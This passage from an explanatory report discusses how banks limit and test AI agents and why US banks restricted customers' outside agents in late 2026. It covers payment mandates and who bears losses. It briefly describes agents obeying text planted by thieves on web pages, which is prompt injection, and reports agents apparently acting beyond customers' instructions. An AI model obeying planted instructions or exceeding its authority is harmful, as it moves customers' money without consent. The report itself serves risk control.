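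Hsu and colleagues list other changes that would normally cancel an agent's approval, including using the agent for a new purpose, letting it take a more consequential class of action, removing an important control and letting it delegate work to other agents in a new way. In their detailed examples, the approval also expires after one month even if nothing has changed. They mention a stricter option in which approval ends automatically after a set number of days unless the bank confirms it with new evidence.

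The bank could keep using the old version of the agent while it runs the new one in shadow mode, rather than turning the agent off. If the old version is no longer available, the agent could go back to preparing refunds for clerks to check. If each check took three minutes, the bank would again need almost four clerks. A bank that has moved those clerks to other jobs may be tempted to keep the new version running untested.

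Banks should also reduce an agent's autonomy when it performs poorly. Suppose staff check 30 of the day's refunds, and the assistant normally gets 0.5% wrong. If that error rate hadn't changed, the sample would contain three or more errors only about once in 2,000 days. If staff find that many, the bank should lower the assistant's limit immediately and look for the cause afterwards, because waiting for an explanation lets the errors continue.

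### Are the limits worth their cost, and do they work?

ASIFMA (2026), which represents financial firms in Asia, objected to the burden and duplicated processes in its response to Singapore's proposed guidelines. The Monetary Authority of Singapore answered that firms may match their controls to the nature and scale of their AI use and introduce them in phases.

Retesting, for example, can be expensive. Suppose testing one agent costs £1,200 in staff time and the bank repeats the test every month. For 140 agents, roughly the number of BNY's digital employees, this would cost about £2 million a year. If each of the 20,000 BNY employees building agents had one in use, it would cost £288 million a year, which no bank would pay to check tools that mostly summarise documents.

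Platform ceilings would reduce the work of testing, because the bank could test the ceiling thoroughly once and check most individual agents automatically. But Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that a fault in the platform would undermine the limits on every agent built on it.

A bank may set limits for an AI agent in its policy but fail to enforce them in its systems. For example, the policy might allow the agent only to read accounts, while the agent's login also lets it change them, perhaps because an engineer copied the settings from a clerk's login. The agent might not try to change an account for months, until it misunderstands a request or follows an attacker's instructions, so a clean record doesn't prove that the limit is enforced.

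Hsu and colleagues propose three increasing levels of assurance to find such gaps. At the first level, the bank compares its documents with its systems' settings without running the agent. At the second, it tests what the agent can do, and at the third, an independent assessor runs the tests. Hsu and colleagues expect banks to find controls that nobody switched on and permissions broader than the policy allows. The first level is cheap enough to use for every agent, and it would catch the copied login.

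There is little public evidence on how much harm these limits prevent. Rajah & Tann and Fintech News Singapore describe where firms have used SAFR but don't report how many wrong actions it stopped or correct ones it delayed. Hsu and colleagues treat the question as open and want to know which of their measures best predict real incidents. The blocking software that Hossain and colleagues tested prevented most forbidden effects, but their experiment didn't involve a bank's systems or customers.

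A bank could collect better evidence by counting the wrong actions its software blocked, the wrong actions it allowed, and the correct actions it blocked or delayed. The number of blocked actions alone would be misleading, because a high number might mean that the limits work well, that the agent has become worse, or that the rules are too strict.

Tests of software limits also need a different design from tests of people. A clerk who catches 70% of 200 inserted errors will probably catch a similar share of similar errors tomorrow. A software cap, however, usually blocks either every attempt by a given route or none. A £50 cap on refunds may block all 300 attempts to exceed it through the refund tool, but not stop the agent from issuing the same refund through the screen that clerks use. A tester would therefore learn more from trying each possible route once than from trying the same route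 300 times.

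## What may a customer's own AI agent do at a bank?

A bank can test and limit its own assistant, but customers decide how much autonomy to give their own agents, and the bank can only decide what to accept from them. In October 2026 several of the largest American banks decided that customers' agents could at most view accounts, not move money. Some then changed their terms so that customers who give an agent access anyway are responsible for what it does.

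### The restrictions of October 2026

Meta launched a personal assistant called Muse in September 2026, and banks began announcing restrictions within weeks. Albu reports that Bank of America told CNBC on 14 October that it was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits until it worked out who is liable for payments that an AI system authorises. JPMorgan Chase said on its quarterly results call that it would block outside agents until it built tools to protect customers, and warned of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands. By 19 October, four of the biggest American banks were blocking agents that used a customer's login, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

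Three days later, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, gave the most detailed account of what banks had seen. Banks were finding outside agents operating in customers' accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent a username and password, which most banks' rules forbid. Some agents had phoned call centres, and some appeared to have done things the customer had not asked for. Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them.

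The evidence for rogue agents is thin and comes mostly from unnamed sources, who did not say how many accounts were involved or give an example of a customer who lost money. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed any "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". The bank could still have blocked agents as a precaution, or seen agents that customers had let in. An agent that seems to act independently may be following an instruction the bank can't see.

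There is better evidence that ordinary use of agents is spreading. Digital Transactions (2026) reports a survey in which 55% of 500 fraud, risk and security leaders said they had already seen legitimate agent activity connected with customers' accounts. Darwinium, the company behind the survey, sells fraud prevention software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

### Why banks prefer read-only access

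With read-only access, an agent can see balances and transactions but can't pay anyone or change anything. Banks already grant it to budgeting apps such as Quicken, and Madison Mills reports that most either allow it for agents or are moving that way. The customer normally approves the connection on the bank's own site instead of giving the app a password. An agent that misunderstands its instructions, or obeys text planted by a thief, can't send money through this connection because it has no payment function.

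Read-only access can still expose a lot of personal data. Under Wells Fargo's *Connect Account Information Terms and Conditions*, a customer can authorise the bank to share data with an outside company, including their date of birth, income, tax data and transaction history. A thief who obtained all this data could impersonate the customer quite convincingly on the phone.

The customer must also complete every payment. This is a small inconvenience and a useful check for a single payment of £8,000, but more of an obstacle for somebody who wants an agent to move their savings whenever another bank offers a better rate. Few people would bother to approve a transfer every fortnight.

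### Why banks can't tell agents apart

An agent that logs in with the right password looks much like the customer. Software can look for signs of automation, such as clicks that are too fast or too regular, but those signs don't show who sent the agent. Suppose three agents log in to one account on the same day. The customer asked one to pay a bill and another only to check the balance, but the second has started to make transfers. A thief with a stolen password runs the third. All three use the same credentials. One bank executive told Madison Mills that the bank struggled to tell agents apart and to know whether a customer had authorised them.

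Many banks' fraud systems raise an alert when several payments follow each other quickly, because thieves often behave that way, but Freshfields points out that a legitimate agent can produce the same pattern within seconds. Speakers at an industry conference in June said that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software that acts as the customer, according to *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026).

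A bank can block every agent if it can recognise software, but to admit only the good ones it must also know who sent each agent and with what instructions. This helps to explain why banks chose broad restrictions. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for logging in, thinks banks are right to limit or refuse agents until they can check who sent them and with what instructions (Daly, 2026, *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*). American Banker's *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance*, an opinion article, proposes "know your agent" checks alongside the identity checks banks already run on customers.

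### How a payment mandate works

A payment mandate is a limited permission that a customer gives to one agent in a form the bank can check. If a customer wants an agent to pay the household bills, the steps might be as follows.

1. The agent's developer registers it with a bank or card network, which gives the agent an identity that other software can verify.
2. The customer proves who they are in the usual way and signs an instruction. It allows this agent to pay four named companies up to £200 at a time and £600 a month, until 30 June.
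3. The bank or card network issues a token, which replaces the password or card number and works only within those limits.
4. The agent presents the token with each payment, and software checks the payee, the amount and how much of the month's £600 is left.
5. If a bill is above £200, the bank asks the customer to confirm it in the bank's own app.

The customer's phone produces the digital signature from the text of the instruction and a secret key, so if somebody later changes £200 to £2,000, the signature no longer matches the text. Shikiar describes the aim as an agent that can show that a verified person authorised it to do certain things within certain limits, with others able to trace what the agent does.

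Under this mandate the agent can pay a £140 electricity bill without asking, but it needs the customer's confirmation to pay a £230 gas bill. The £8,000 payment fails because the new payee is not one of the four companies, even if the agent has inferred that the customer wanted it. The mandate also limits the loss if a thief takes control of the agent. The thief can send at most £600 a month, and only to companies the customer already pays, whereas a thief with the customer's password might empty the account.

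Card networks already use parts of this design. They give an agent a token in place of the card details, and the customer can limit how much the agent spends with it and on what, according to Freshfields. One such scheme, Mastercard Agent Pay, was live when Pape wrote in June. The scheme covers card payments, so it doesn't determine what an agent may do once it has logged in to a bank account.

A mandate proves that the agent had permission, but not that it did what the customer wanted. If the customer allows up to £900 for a flight to Argentina and the agent books the wrong week for £850, the payment still passes every check. At a conference in November, speakers discussed how a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised (PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026)). If the agent passed on the customer's original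 instruction, the bank could compare it with the purchase, but would also learn more about the customer's plans.

Yan's experiment with a personal agent showed that confirmation has the same weakness as other kinds of human approval. The confirmation screen should therefore come from the bank and show the real payee and amount, since an agent that has misunderstood the request will probably describe it wrongly too. With a high cap, customers have fewer payments to confirm and may check each one more carefully, but more money is at risk.

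British and EU rules also generally require a customer to authenticate an electronic payment with two independent factors, such as a PIN and a fingerprint, and an agent can't supply a fingerprint. Freshfields suggests a token showing that the customer has recently completed these checks, valid for a limited time and purpose. The rules don't mention authentication by software, so firms may need to ask the regulator whether such a token is enough.

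A simpler alternative is a wallet that the customer fills in advance. If it contains £300, the agent can spend up to £300 without asking, and it can't reach the rest of the customer's money even if the software that checks each payment fails. Axios' *AI's threat to your money* (2026) describes a similar approach among cryptocurrency owners, who keep everyday money in a wallet connected to the internet and savings in one that stays offline. A prefilled wallet works poorly for large or unpredictable payments. It also loses its main advantage if it refills automatically from the customer's bank account when it runs low.

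### Who pays under American law?

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its rules, Regulation E, limit what consumers lose when somebody takes money from their account without authority. If a thief uses a stolen card or password to take $8,000, a customer who tells the bank within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. A customer who reports later can lose up to $500, or more if they don't report the transfer within 60 days of the statement that shows it.

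The protection has an exception for transfers by someone to whom the customer gave the means of access. *AI in banking*, by Backbase, which sells banking software, gives the example of a customer who hands a friend a payment card to buy a sandwich. If the friend buys a Tesla, the bank need not refund the money. The customer can end the friend's authority by telling the bank, which is then liable for any later transfers the friend makes.

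Evotek's *Navigating Agentic Commerce* points out that it is unclear whether an AI agent counts as a "person" for this purpose. The uncertainty probably helps customers less than they might expect. Regulation E counts companies as persons, so the exception may well apply to the developer that runs the agent. If the agent runs on the customer's own computer, the customer could argue that there may be no other person involved. But a transfer is unauthorised only if somebody other than the customer initiated it, so the customer could still lose.

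The table applies the rule to an $8,000 loss where the agent has the customer's password. No court appears to have settled the harder cases.

| What happens | Is the transfer unauthorised? | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads its instructions and pays the wrong person | Probably not, because the customer gave it access | The customer |
| A thief plants text on a web page, and the agent obeys it | Unclear, because the agent had access but the thief caused the payment | Open to dispute |
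| A thief steals the password from the agent's developer and logs in | Probably, because the customer never gave the thief access | The bank, apart from $50 if the customer reports it promptly |
| The agent pays somebody after the customer has told the bank to stop accepting it | Yes | The bank |

Credit cards come under a different law, which also limits the customer's loss from unauthorised use to $50. However, a payment is authorised if the agent had the customer's actual, implied or apparent authority, and a customer who gave an agent the card number to go shopping will find it hard to deny that the agent had authority.

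### What the banks' new terms say

Citi added a section on outside agents to its online terms in November. Citi cautions customers against using these agents (Citi, 2026). If a customer uses one anyway, Citi will treat "any access and actions taken by the agent as authorized by You", even if the agent misread its instructions or went beyond them. The same applies if the agent's copy of the password leaks and somebody else uses it. Citi also says it has no duty to investigate whether such actions were valid. The section does not apply to agents that Citi itself provides.

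Wells Fargo and Truist have published milder summaries of their changes. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) says that, from 24 November, requests through an outside agent "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The agreement itself appears stricter. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes it as saying that an agent's instructions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification".

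Truist's terms, which take effect on 14 January 2027, let agents connect only by a method the bank has approved, and it has not approved any. Under its *Service agreement updates to Online and Mobile Banking*, the bank may also, where the law allows, treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own until the customer changes their login details or tells the bank that the agent no longer has permission. This is close to Regulation E, because the customer can end the agent's authority.

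PNC and Citizens have changed their terms in the same direction, according to a Korean news report by 송 (2026), *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. PNC already had a rule for Zelle, an American service for sending money to friends and family. PNC's *Zelle Terms of Use* forbid customers to share their login with a third party, except in legally authorised situations such as a power of attorney.

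A contract can't remove the rights that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act gives consumers. Citi therefore probably can't enforce its clause on leaked passwords in the case of the thief who stole the password from the developer. The disclaimer about investigating is also doubtful, because Regulation E requires a bank to investigate when a consumer reports an unauthorised transfer. The clauses may still discourage claims, since a customer who reads that Citi regards the theft as authorised may never ask for the money back. Small businesses have less protection because Regulation E covers only consumers' accounts, so the bank's terms matter much more to them.

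In early December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining how these terms assign liability for agents. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was considering whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers. Regulators had privately welcomed the restrictions on access in October, according to Albu, although officials thought the law might need clarifying. A regulator can consistently want banks to keep agents out and object to customers paying when banks fail to do so. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect the question to reach the courts.

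### Who might pay in Britain?

British banks have less freedom to refuse. Since 2018 they have had to accept payment instructions from authorised third parties that act with the customer's consent, unless they have a good reason to refuse, such as suspected fraud. An agent could send instructions this way if its developer, or a partner, were authorised. It would not need the customer's password, and the bank would know which company had sent the instruction.

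Britain has no specific rule on who pays for an agent's mistakes. Freshfields suggests that regulators might borrow from the rule for customers tricked into sending money to fraudsters. The customer's bank must usually refund them, up to £85,000, and the bank that received the money pays half of the refund. If the same rule covered agents and a fraudster tricked one into sending £8,000, each bank would pay £4,000. The comparison doesn't cover mistakes without fraud, such as an agent misreading a message and paying the wrong person.

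Freshfields asks whether the FCA's Consumer Duty might require banks to accommodate customers who want agents to make payments, but notes that protecting customers could sometimes mean keeping agents out altogether.

### Safety, competition and the right to delegate

Banks can make a good case for caution. They would have to handle the disputes and refund many of the losses, although they didn't build the agents and often can't identify them. A customer who gives an agent a password to pay one bill also lets it do almost everything else in the account. Open Banker's *Who Does the Agent Work For?* adds that the agent does not really work for the consumer. Its developer might, for example, earn a commission when the agent moves a customer's savings to a particular bank.

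But banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. American current accounts pay 0.1% interest on average, while an agent might automatically move spare cash to accounts that pay 3.3% to 5%, according to Albu's summary of research by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. A customer with $10,000 to spare would earn $400 a year at 4% and $10 at the average rate. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on these deposits would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings.

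That figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because people need some cash for everyday spending and many would never use an agent. If banks had to pay 3% on only a fifth of the money, it would cost them about $9 billion. The economist was also concerned about lending, because banks use these cheap deposits to fund loans. Even so, letting banks keep paying low interest to customers who don't get round to moving their money is a weak reason to stop those customers from getting help.

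Supporters of access can also argue that people already let accountants and relatives deal with their banks, and that a power of attorney can give somebody far more control than a bill-paying agent needs. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their financial data and defines "consumer" to include an agent acting for one, although the right covers information and not payments. Citi's exemption for its own agents makes the new terms look less neutral, but Citi has a fair reason for it, since it can test and limit the agents it provides.

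A ban may also weaken security if it leaves customers with no safe way to do what they want. Budgeting apps logged in with customers' passwords until banks offered them separate data connections. If banks refuse mandates as well as passwords, some customers will keep sharing passwords, which give an agent the most power and the bank the least information. Banks seem to recognise this. A trade group for American retail banks accepts that agents could save people time and improve their finances (Consumer Bankers Association). *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) reports that some of the banks that block agents are helping to design an official way for Meta's agents to get access.

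The developer can do more than anyone else to prevent an agent's mistakes, but neither Regulation E nor the banks' new terms require the developer to pay for the resulting losses. Banks have less reason to build better checks if customers bear those losses, and more reason to refuse every agent if they must bear the losses themselves. Freshfields suggests that banks make agreements with developers to share the risk. A bank might admit only agents whose developers promise to cover, say, half of any loss from a misread instruction. That would reward careful testing, but Meta could afford such a promise much more easily than a small developer with a better agent.
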